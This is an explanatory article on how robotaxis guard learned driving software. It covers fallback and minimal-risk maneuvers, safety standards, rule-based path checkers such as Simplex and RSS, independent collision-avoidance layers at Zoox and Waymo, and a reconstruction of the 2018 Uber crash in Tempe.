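# Fallback layers and minimal-risk maneuvers in robotaxis

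## Modular driving stacks, fallback and the minimal risk condition

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers with no human driver, on board or remote. Waymo, Zoox, Baidu and Pony.ai operate robotaxis, Aurora operates driverless trucks, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated robotaxis in San Francisco until late 2023. The hardware and software that do all the driving are called an automated driving system (ADS). Developers build large parts of an ADS by training neural networks on recorded driving instead of writing rules for every case. Nobody can prove that such a network will always behave correctly, so developers add other safeguards. Rule-based checks screen the car's planned path, separate collision-avoidance systems can brake on their own, duplicate hardware takes over when parts break, and planned stopping maneuvers bring the vehicle to rest when it cannot continue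 the trip.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *J3016* (2021), a recommended practice published by the engineering society SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Robotaxis are Level 4, so the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions engineers designed it for.

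### One decision in a modular stack

In a robotaxi with a modular stack, separate pieces of software handle the stages between detecting a pedestrian and braking. ISO (2020), the international standards body, lists localization, perception, prediction and planning, and motion control as elements for developers to verify one by one.

Localization places the car on a stored map by matching sensor data against it, mostly with hand-written geometric methods. Perception relies mainly on machine learning. Networks trained on labelled camera images and laser scans might detect a shape near the kerb, classify it as a pedestrian and estimate its position and speed. A tracker, often a hand-written statistical filter, then links detections over time so that later stages receive a single pedestrian with a history of movement.

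Prediction takes that history, the map and the other road users, and produces several possible futures with a probability for each, such as the pedestrian crossing, stopping at the edge of the lane, or stepping back. This stage is usually learned too. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that Cruise's cars used learned prediction. The planner generates candidate paths, each a timed series of positions and speeds, and scores them for collision risk, traffic law and comfort. Early planners used hand-written search and hand-tuned scores, but developers now use neural networks for more of the generating and scoring. Motion control, which turns the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle, remains largely hand-written. Companies publish little about exactly how they divide this work, so this describes the typical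 arrangement rather than any one vehicle.

If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, it needs roughly 12.5 metres to stop. If the stack takes half a second to respond, the car travels another 5.6 metres before braking and stops after 18 metres, just short of the pedestrian. If the prediction stage then follows a wrong prediction for another half second, the stopping distance grows to nearly 24 metres and the car hits the pedestrian.

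The stack is modular because each stage passes on output that an engineer can read, such as a list of objects, a set of predicted paths or a planned path. A checker, a component that judges another component's output, can therefore inspect the planned path before the car follows it. End-to-end learning, in which developers train one network or several joined networks from sensor input to planned path, leaves fewer readable outputs to inspect.

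### Fallback and the duty at Level 4

SAE International calls the real-time work of driving the dynamic driving task. Fallback is the response when the ADS cannot continue that task, and at Level 4 its only aim is to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International defines this as a "stable, stopped condition", meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the vehicle cannot or should not finish its trip. Under this definition, the car may stop in its current path, leave the active lanes first, or drive itself back to a depot. During fallback, the ADS may limit its speed and steering and temporarily operate outside its ODD.

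*J3016* has no entry for the minimal-risk maneuver, the driving that brings the vehicle to the minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard devoted to the maneuver, defines it as an attempt to stop in the safest achievable way. That is seldom the quickest way, so hard emergency braking does not count. The vehicle may break a traffic rule, for example by stopping in a lane. Once the maneuver has begun, the ADS cannot return to normal driving by itself. A temporary halt inside the ODD, after which the car drives on, does not qualify.

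The ADS in a Level 4 robotaxi must reach a minimal risk condition without human help because there may be no one in the car responsible for taking over. At Level 3, the ADS may ask a person in the driver's seat to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person responds. A Level 4 robotaxi may be empty or have no driver's seat, and SAE International holds that passengers are neither drivers nor standby drivers. Remote assistance does not change this, because its staff advise the vehicle while the ADS continues to perform the driving and the fallback. The ADS can perform fallback only if enough of it still works after the failure, which is why SAE International's examples include backup power and spare computing modules.

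How good the stop must be is less settled. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argued in a 2022 essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) that the definition is circular without a minimum standard. If a minimal risk condition is whatever stopped state an ADS can manage at the time, any ADS that reliably stops somewhere meets the definition. A feature that merely halts in its lane when the human fails to respond, long the standard example of Level 3, would then count as Level 4.

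Smith proposes separating the condition that an ADS can attain from the condition that one should expect of it. When a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, no driver could reach the shoulder, so a stop in lane satisfies both. When a collision with a deer destroys the sensors that the ADS needs to find a clear path to the shoulder, a stop in lane may be the best it can attain. But the car was otherwise able to reach the shoulder, so in Smith's terms the ADS has failed.

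During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stood in intersections and traffic lanes. Smith wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle is arguably Level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane to wait for remote assistance where a human driver would not.

Koopman points out that, despite its name, a minimal risk condition does not guarantee the lowest risk available, only a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash, and that *J3016* disclaims any safety scope. In October 2023, a Cruise car pulling over after a crash dragged a pedestrian who lay under it. Standards writers have been moving away from the lowest-risk definition for some years. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records that the British standards body defined the term in January 2020 as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but that by June its definition referred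 only to reducing the risk.

A May 2026 amendment to the United Nations' draft of the first international regulation for driverless vehicles replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In an April 2026 proposal, SAE International observed that the draft did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A car can therefore meet the definition of a completed fallback even if it has stopped somewhere dangerous.

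### What sets fallback off

SAE International recognises two triggers for fallback at Level 4, a system failure and an exit from the ODD. ISO left the decision to start a minimal-risk maneuver out of its standard because the industry has no general agreement on how to classify the cases. A wrong judgement that raises no alarm matters at least as much as SAE's two triggers when assessing how useful the protective layers are.

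A detected fault is a hardware or software failure that the vehicle's own monitoring picks up. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 ADS loses a computing module and switches to a redundant one to reach a minimal risk condition. Engineers can prepare for such faults part by part. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith et al., 2020) reports that Waymo specifies redundant brake and steering actuators in the vehicles it buys and matches its responses to the particular failure.

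An ODD exit occurs when the vehicle meets conditions it was not designed for, such as fog that thickens beyond the permitted limit during a trip. The safety argument for a Level 4 vehicle usually covers only its ODD, so it holds only if the vehicle has some way of staying inside. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* treats the minimal risk condition as a way to do this. But under *J3016* the ADS itself determines when a change in conditions is serious enough to require fallback, so the car will keep driving if its software underestimates the fog.

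That would be an undetected misjudgement, meaning a wrong perception, prediction or plan made while every component works as built. The pedestrian at the kerb is a plainer example. Suppose the prediction network gives a 95 percent probability that the pedestrian will stop at the edge of the lane, so the planner holds the car's speed, but the pedestrian keeps walking. No sensor has failed, no computer has missed a deadline, and the car is well inside its ODD. The example is realistic. Koopman notes that investigators of the Cruise crash identified no hardware or software failure.

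Fallback can do least about errors of this kind. It needs a signal to start, and the confidence figure that might have triggered it comes from the same network that made the error. Another component, using different data or reasoning, has to detect the error. It also has to avoid false alarms, since a car that brakes hard for phantom pedestrians creates a danger of its own. Detection must also come early. In the example above, half a second makes the difference between a stop and a collision, and the clearest evidence that the prediction was wrong is the pedestrian's next step. Even if fallback does start, it will plan its route to the roadside from the same mistaken picture of the surroundings.

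Robotaxis therefore rely mostly on ordinary collision avoidance. SAE International counts emergency braking for other road users as part of normal driving, and ISO specifies that collision avoidance runs independently of the minimal-risk maneuver and in parallel with it.

### Two standards and the safety case

Two engineering standards address different causes of harm. ISO 26262, on functional safety, covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor, a flipped bit in memory, or a bug that makes a component depart from its specification. Engineers identify the hazard each malfunction could cause, assign the hazard an integrity level, and add detection and redundancy to match. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm from a system that works as specified but is not good enough. For example, it would cover a detector that too often misses people in dark clothing at night,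 even with no fault in its hardware or software.

Malfunctions and insufficiencies call for different work. Engineers know the correct behaviour when a component malfunctions, so they can build a monitor that detects departures from it. An insufficiency is a flaw in the specified behaviour itself, so they have to search for the situations that expose it. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Testing uncovers unknown hazardous scenarios so that designers can address them, but the number still undiscovered is always an estimate. ISO 26262 covers detected faults, so a developer could meet all its requirements and still field a car that misreads pedestrians. Undetected misjudgements of that kind fall under ISO 21448. An ODD exit can involve either standard, because a broken sensor and a poor fog detector can each keep the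 car from recognizing the exit.

Neither standard determines whether a given robotaxi may carry the public. To argue that it may, developers write a safety case, which the standard UL 4600 defines as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition for Waymo's own case. A safety case supports a claim about the whole service with narrower claims, each with its own evidence. One might be that losing the main computer never leaves the car without control, supported by tests in which engineers cut the computer's power. Another might be that the car yields to pedestrians reliably enough, supported by simulations and road miles. The first claim depends on a protective layer and the second on testing the learned driver,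 so a safety case shows, at least in principle, how much the overall claim relies on each.

The top claim of a safety case is usually "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable when it is "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Under this definition, some risk will remain, and the limit is a social judgement that developers have to translate into measurable thresholds, as Waymo does in its approval criteria. The same test now has legal force abroad. The UN regulation adopted on 24 June 2026 is built around a safety case and requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving (2026), in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge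 that people who assemble a safety case tend to gather the evidence that favours it.

A formal guarantee would be stronger than any such argument, but none is available for a learned module of this size. A proof needs an exact statement of the property to be proved, and nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why developers train a network to recognize one. Some narrower properties can be stated exactly, such as that small changes to one particular image leave its label unchanged. However, the time that exact methods need to prove them can grow exponentially with the number of units in the network, and a proof about one image does not cover others. Mathematical rules for keeping a safe distance constrain the planned path instead of the network. They assume that perception has located everyone correctly, and Webb and colleagues add that experts would first have to agree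 on the values to use in the rules across a wide range of traffic. Favarò and colleagues accordingly decline to present Waymo's approach as a guarantee.

### The layers in order

From the planned path to the final stop, the protection around a learned driver consists of these layers:

1. A checker compares the planned path with fixed rules and can reject or replace it.
2. A separate collision-avoidance system brakes or steers when an impact is imminent, whatever the main planner has chosen.
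3. Monitors look for faults and for ODD exit, while duplicate computers, power supplies, brakes and steering keep the vehicle controllable after a failure.
4. A minimal-risk maneuver brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, on the shoulder if it can get there and in its lane if it cannot.
5. If the ADS can no longer control the vehicle at all, a failure mitigation strategy built into the vehicle itself brings it to a controlled stop wherever it happens to be. SAE International does not count this stop as part of fallback.

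## Rule-based checks on the planned path

A checker on the planned path can catch some misjudgements that fault monitors miss, because it examines the path itself rather than the health of the parts that produced it. Unlike the learned planner, it is a short program of explicit rules that engineers can read, test closely and sometimes prove correct. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a validation layer of this general kind.

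### One cycle of proposing and checking

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that shows the whole cycle, though only in simulation. At each time step, two planners receive the same map and the same list of road users, with positions and speeds. One planner uses a neural network trained on recorded driving. The other is hand-written and chooses among 15 candidate paths, which combine five target speeds with three positions in the lane. Each planner proposes one path.

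The checker then projects every other road user forward at its current velocity and discards any proposed path on which the car would cause a collision within two seconds. A scoring function ranks the remaining paths by progress, comfort and time to collision. It also marks down paths that leave the drivable area or run against traffic, faults the checker does not test for. The car follows the higher-scoring path until the next step. If both paths fail the collision check, the car brakes in a straight line at 8 metres per second squared and resumes normal driving once a proposed path passes.

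Nothing checks the emergency stop itself, since the car needs some command to follow when every other option has failed. Straight-line braking is a reasonable default, but it could cause a crash on a bend or with a truck close behind. The system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) also brakes when no path passes, and this braking lacks the assurance of a verified path. A rejection doesn't start a minimal-risk maneuver in either system; the car brakes to avoid a collision and then continues its trip.

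Le Large and colleagues tested their system on 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan, a benchmark built on recorded traffic. The car caused 40 collisions with the checker off and 16 with it on. Each planner running alone caused 25 with the milder safety check its designers had given it, which worked only below 5 metres per second and braked about half as hard. With the stricter checker instead, the planners running alone caused 15 and 17, so using both together did not reduce collisions further. Having a second planner did make emergency stops rarer. At least one proposal failed in 0.70 percent of time steps, but both failed in only 0.12 percent, so the car usually had another path to take.

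The team inspected the 16 remaining collisions and found that ten were unavoidable for any planner because of flaws in the benchmark, such as scenarios that begin with a crash already under way. In two more, the other vehicle was at fault. The last four, which better planning alone would not have prevented, came from noisy perception and from the checker's assumption that everyone keeps moving at a constant velocity.

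### The Simplex architecture

The idea is older than learned driving. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues described the Simplex architecture in 1998 as a way to upgrade control software safely while it runs. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They can still use the fast one and always get a correct result, usually quickly, if a simple test confirms that its output is in order, a protected routine stops it from adding or losing items, and the slow program takes over when the fast one fails or runs late.

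There may be no test for whether a vehicle's steering command is correct, so Simplex applies a weaker test, which is whether a simple, trusted controller could still recover after the command. If it could not, the system rejects the command. Otherwise, the system accepts it without proof that it is correct. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which flies on sophisticated new control software but should stay within the limits that an older controller, based on the 747's well-understood control laws, can handle.

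The system has to switch from the complex controller to the simple one early. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of seminar slides on a 2001 paper by Sha, Foo compares a late switch to braking a car just before it hits a wall. Engineers therefore calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the system within its limits, and the system switches at the edge of that region. Foo explicitly allows neural networks in the complex controller.

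An aircraft's recovery region depends mostly on its own dynamics, but a car's also depends on what other drivers do, which no calculation can bound without assumptions about them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) supplies such assumptions. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, shows how RSS fits into Simplex. The switching logic tests whether an RSS safety condition still holds. If it doesn't, the backup controller carries out the response that RSS prescribes, and the learned planner regains control once the condition holds again. Engineers have to write and prove a rule for each type of driving situation. There are a great many types, and the learned planner drives unchecked in any that the rules don't cover.

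### RSS for car following

RSS comes from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They estimated that a developer aiming for one fatality per billion hours would need to drive some 30 billion miles to show it, and to start again after every change to the planning software. So they turned five rules of careful driving into mathematics:

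1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule, applied to two cars in one lane, gives a minimum gap:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

- d_min is the smallest safe distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead. If the formula gives a negative number, d_min is zero.
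- v_r is the speed of the rear car, here the robotaxi, and v_f is the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time, the longest delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the greatest acceleration the rear car might apply during that delay.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will apply after the delay.
- b_max is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, if it accelerates the whole time. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last subtracts the distance the front car needs to stop.

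When the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. The car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

The proof starts with the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max while the rear car accelerates for the full response time and then brakes at only b_min. Because the proof assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, the front car slows faster once the two cars reach the same speed, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars are at rest, so a starting gap larger than d_min keeps it above zero throughout. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole trip by induction. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and each dangerous stretch begins just as a safe gap runs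 out, so the proper response ends that stretch without a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later presented a proof for motion along the lane that was checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

This proves that the rear car will never hit the front car from behind if several assumptions hold. The front car must not brake harder than b_max or roll backwards. The rear car must respond within ρ and brake at b_min or harder on the actual road surface. The speeds and the gap used in the formula must also be correct.

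Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The first three terms are 10, 0.25 and 55.1 metres, and subtracting the fourth, 25 metres, leaves a gap of about 40 metres. The cars cover that distance in about two seconds, which matches the two-second rule that Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* cites as the human equivalent.

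If the car ahead is stationary, the last term is zero and the gap rises to about 65 metres. If perception wrongly measures the stationary car's speed as 20 metres per second, the checker passes any gap above 40 metres, so the robotaxi starts its response 25 metres too late. In the worst case, braking at 4 metres per second squared, it hits the stationary car at about 50 km/h. Braking at 8 metres per second squared could stop it with less than 3 metres to spare, but only if something corrects the speed reading. Otherwise, the gap would pass the check again after about 0.7 seconds of braking.

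### Disputed values and blame

The calculation is simple, but the required gap depends heavily on values that engineers choose. In the example above, raising b_min from 4 to 6 metres per second squared cuts the gap from 40 metres to 22. Keeping b_min at 4 but assuming that the front car could stop instantly raises the gap to 65 metres, the same as for a stationary car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a higher b_max covers more real braking but makes the car so defensive that traffic cannot flow normally.

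In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated that the safe gap between two cars at 25 metres per second could range from 1.4 metres, for a robotaxi with excellent brakes behind a car with poor ones, to 727 metres, for a robotaxi on ice behind a car with exceptional grip. A robotaxi cannot measure the brakes of the car ahead, and its own may be wet, worn or overheated. Averages for a road are not enough to set the gap either, because one car's tires can be on cleared pavement while the other's are on ice. Koopman and colleagues, whose research Intel funded while it owned Mobileye, propose dividing the ODD into small regions, such as dry, flat highway or icy hills, and proving a safe gap for each. It would still be uncertain whether the car had recognized which region it was in.

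Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. If the robotaxi brakes harder than the car ahead, the two can collide partway through braking even though their calculated stopping points are well apart. Take two cars at 20 metres per second, with the response time and acceleration from the earlier example, but let the robotaxi brake at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at 4. The original formula gives a minimum gap of zero, although the robotaxi closes in by almost 2 metres before the distance between the cars starts to grow. The 2017 proof excludes this case by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max, so a checker should either enforce that assumption or use Koopman and colleagues' corrected formula.

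*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* raised two objections to such "envelope" methods in 2020, without naming RSS. One was the difficulty, noted earlier, of agreeing on the input values. The spread in the gaps above supports this objection, and the 2017 RSS paper had already conceded part of it. That paper argued that regulators should set the values, because they define what every driver may assume about everyone else.

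Some of that work has since moved to the engineering association IEEE, which published a standard setting out a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios for such models (IEEE, 2022). IEEE (2023) lists a Waymo employee as vice chair of the working group, with a chair from Uber and a secretary from Zoox. The objection still has force, because agreeing on which assumptions to consider is easier than agreeing on a number for each.

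Waymo also objected that some envelope methods focus on how a car can avoid being at fault and do not fully address what it should do when someone else behaves unreasonably. The checker in *Mosaic* is open to this criticism because it tests only for collisions that the car would cause.

Shashua, who co-developed RSS, had answered a similar complaint three years earlier in *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), writing that human judgment includes "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". Under RSS, a green light does not entitle a car to hit a vehicle that is blocking the junction, and a car may cross a solid line to escape a crash. Formally, when another driver fails to respond properly, the robotaxi must look for an evasive maneuver and take it if one exists. The maneuver must avoid a collision if the other driver carries on as before, restore a safe distance and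 respect the robotaxi's duties to everyone else. The robotaxi may not choose a lesser crash over a worse one, since Shashua argues that a car cannot judge severity reliably and might, for example, miss a baby in the back seat.

That answers the objection as far as RSS's rules go, but the mathematical guarantee is narrower. *Vision Zero* (2019) states that the guarantees hold when all road users comply with RSS. When one of them does not, RSS requires the car to escape if it can, but cannot guarantee that it can. Installing only the following-distance formula leaves out even that requirement. Shashua also reported that RSS assigned fault in line with common sense in all 37 crash types from a US government study, but this is not evidence that RSS prevents crashes.

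### Aurora's invariants

Aurora uses fixed rules more selectively, mainly where traffic law is already clear, and leaves most other decisions to learning. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, calls this "Verifiable AI" in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024). He uses a lane change to show why rules alone are not enough. The decision is obvious when the lane is empty or a truck is alongside, but when the gap is tight, it depends on whether a driver who slows slightly is making room and on how close the exit is. No simple set of rules covers this, whereas the Texas traffic code is clear about red lights. Aurora therefore encodes rules such as stopping at red as invariants, a computer science term for properties that stay true while a program runs. Within these limits, the planner learns from expert drivers. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the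 same division.

Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that Aurora's planner proposes a broad set of paths many times a second, leaving out those the truck could not physically drive. A ranker then scores them, and the truck follows the highest-scoring one until the next round. To train the ranker, Aurora's engineers fit a reward function that makes the paths chosen by expert drivers the most probable in each recorded scene. Where experts have too little experience for the ranker to learn from, staff label simulated situations instead.

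Aurora also enforces its invariants and other complex requirements at the ranking stage. Many of them cover rare events with little good data, such as wrong-way traffic on an interstate or another driver running a red light. The ranker also does not select a path that avoids one collision by causing another, a restriction similar to the fifth rule of RSS.

Simplex separates the trusted component from the complex one so that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the trusted component. Aurora's posts describe invariants inside the planner, next to the learned scores. The invariants may still always hold, but this design requires Aurora to show that the planner applies them correctly whatever the learned part produces, and the posts do not include that evidence. Urmson argues against purely end-to-end systems on the grounds that their developers will end up adding rules to the output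 one by one, for instance to stop a car from rolling through stop signs as people do. His argument is plausible, but he competes with those developers.

### What a shared picture of the road hides

Invariants also depend on concepts the software can represent. Bagnell notes that engineers can write a rule against leaving the roadway only if the software has a meaningful notion of "roadway". The software gets that notion from perception and the map, and both can be wrong.

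*AI Transparency* (Bagnell, 2024) lists what Aurora's engineers would look for if a truck failed to move at a green light: the truck may have missed the signal, misread its colour, wrongly expected another driver to run a red light, or made a bad decision. A rule check can catch only some of these errors when a truck is about to run a red light. The invariant blocks the path if perception reports red and the planner still proposes to go, but if perception misreports the light as green, the path satisfies the invariant and the truck drives through.

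A checker that shares the planner's perception can catch bad decisions about things the car has perceived correctly, such as a path through a known vehicle or a gap that is too short. It can also catch some prediction errors if it makes its own assumptions about how others will move. For example, RSS allows for hard braking by the car ahead even when the prediction network does not predict it. But the checker cannot catch a pedestrian that perception missed, a wrong speed or a misplaced lane edge, because it uses the same incorrect data as the planner. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats both layers.

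Pedestrians are difficult for a checker to handle even when the car perceives them correctly. A checker could have caught the earlier error about the pedestrian at the kerb by assuming that anyone standing there might step out, but the car would then have to slow for everyone on the sidewalk. Koopman and colleagues make the same point about parked cars, arguing that traffic would be constantly gridlocked if a robotaxi treated each one as hiding a child about to run out. They suggest adjusting caution to context, for example by slowing sharply when a ball rolls into the street, though this works only if the car detects the ball.

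Hasuo lists several ways to make RSS more tolerant of perception errors, including allowing for measurement error in the rules, using a network's own confidence scores, and checking whether different sensors disagree. The drawback of extra margin is that the car must leave a larger gap. In the earlier example, allowing for a 5 metre-per-second error in the front car's speed raises the gap from 40 metres to 51. Confidence scores help only if they are low when the network is wrong. No margin can protect a pedestrian who is missing from the list of objects, so some developers give a checker its own sensors and perception software.

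## Independent collision-avoidance systems beneath the main planner

Zoox's robotaxis have such a checker, called the Collision Avoidance System. It uses its own perception software to look for obstacles along the car's intended path and can intervene if the main planner is about to steer the car into one. It has to detect obstacles early enough for the car to stop, but it shouldn't brake for people who aren't in danger.

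### Zoox's collision-avoidance system

In the safety case it published in August 2026, Zoox confirmed that the layer exists. The company's summary, reprinted as CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework*, describes an "extra layer of collision checking" with its own perception and algorithms. The layer decides whether the planned path is safe to execute or whether to intervene, which The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) calls a veto. The summary gives no further design details. According to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026), the safety case reflects Zoox's own method and assumptions, not an independent certification. An earlier safety report, Zoox (2021), focused on the vehicle and left the driving software to future reports.

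Zoox's undated job advertisement for a *Senior/Staff Software Engineer* describes a system that runs in parallel with the main AI software. Its perception component processes raw sensor data using a combination of deep learning and interpretable geometric methods. It looks for near-collisions along the car's intended path and must work within tight limits on computing power. The advertisement is good evidence of what Zoox is building, but weaker evidence of what its cars run today.

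Most of what is public about the mechanism comes from Zoox's patents, and a patent may cover a design that the company never used. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Perception System*, describe a mainly geometric version that works as follows:

1. The system receives the planned path and marks out a corridor along it, using the car's width and speed plus a margin for effects such as tire slip.
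2. It selects the sensor data that fall inside the corridor and ignores the rest.
3. It fits a curve to the road surface and sorts the data into ground and objects. The curve matters on hills, where a system that assumed flat ground could mistake the rising road for an obstacle.
4. It estimates the position and speed of the nearest object, and calculates how far the car would travel before stopping on that slope and surface.
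5. It approves the path if the nearest object and the furthest visible ground both lie beyond the stopping distance. Otherwise the car plans again or switches to another maneuver, such as emergency braking or pulling over.

The condition about visible ground means that a path fails if the sensors cannot detect the road over the car's full stopping distance, even if no obstacle has appeared. The system also does not need to identify an object, because a path blocked by a person, a bicycle or a fallen mattress fails the same test.

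A corridor check is less useful when someone is about to step off the kerb, because that person is not yet in the corridor. A later Zoox patent with the same title, *Collision avoidance perception system* (2023), adds learned prediction. Separate neural networks handle different types of sensor, so one might use only laser data and another only camera images. Each network maps the areas around the car that are occupied now and those it predicts will be occupied soon, for example at half-second intervals up to two seconds ahead.

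The system then combines the maps, and the patent lists several ways to do it. A majority vote among three sensors discards anything that only one of them detects, whether it is a phantom obstacle or a real pedestrian. Using the map with the highest confidence can keep that pedestrian in the combined map, but it relies on a single sensor, which may give a wrong reading with high confidence.

*Collision Avoidance System* (King, Smeds and colleagues, 2020), a Zoox patent application, gives the most detailed account of what the second system can do. The main planner sends it a preferred path and a contingency path, which might bring the car to a stop. The second system checks that each path is recent, fits the car's actual position and stays within the limits of the steering and brakes. It also checks each path for collisions with objects it has detected itself.

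If the preferred path fails, the second system can warn the main planner of the time to collision and the object's position and speed, so the planner can propose a better path. It can also switch to the contingency path, modify that path to stop sooner, or brake as hard as possible. It keeps control until it receives a signal to release the car.

In a more recent Zoox application, Laurense, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) describe how the car returns to normal driving. While the car slows or stops, the main component plans a new path from the car's current state, and the car follows that path if the hazard has gone.

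### Waymo's backup collision detection

Waymo described a similar layer in its September 2020 safety report, which listed "independent collision avoidance systems" among the redundant equipment in its cars (Waymo, 2020). These systems constantly scanned the road immediately ahead and behind for pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and other objects. They slowed or stopped the car in the rare event that the primary system did not detect or respond to something in the car's path. This description covers both a main computer that has crashed and a working one that has missed a pedestrian. It does not specify which sensors the backup used or how hard it could brake.

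Waymo's current cars may or may not still have these systems. The validation layer in Waymo's 2025 account of its AI, mentioned in the previous section, could be their successor or a separate addition. Waymo's paper *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, tests how the complete ADS handles conflicts that other road users start, so a good result could come entirely from the main planner.

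### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat at the wheel but was looking down, and a television show was streaming on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

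The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h (44 mph). Over the next four seconds, the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure, so the misjudgement went undetected.

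The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. If avoiding a crash required more than these limits allowed, the software suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this pause began. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car perform extreme maneuvers for no reason.

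After the one-second delay, the car still could not avoid the woman within its braking limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and hit her at 63 km/h (39 mph).

Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the pause began. If it had braked at the full 7 metres per second squared from that moment, it would have arrived at about 28 km/h and nearly half a second later than it did, which might have given the woman time to get clear. But Uber allowed braking to increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. Under that limit, removing the pause alone would have achieved little, because the car would still have arrived at about 56 km/h.

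The Volvo's factory emergency braking, sold as City Safety, was an independent layer that could have helped. It used a radar and a camera to detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. Volvo and Uber told NTSB investigators this was because the two systems' radars operated on the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to assign priority if both systems sent it commands.

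Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system detected her from 50 metres away, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 of the 20 runs, because slowing down gave her time to walk out of its way. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h (10 mph).

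These results probably overstate the system's performance. Volvo was assessing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the woman walked in a straight line at constant speed. The three slow impacts also seem to require City Safety to cut the car's speed by more than 28 mph, the maximum reduction the NTSB lists for pedestrians. Even so, City Safety could have done much worse than in the simulation and still improved on a 39 mph impact.

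Uber later changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake at the permitted maximum even when it cannot avoid a crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If that is right, fixing the main software would have gained much more time than leaving the factory system on.

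### Late braking and false braking

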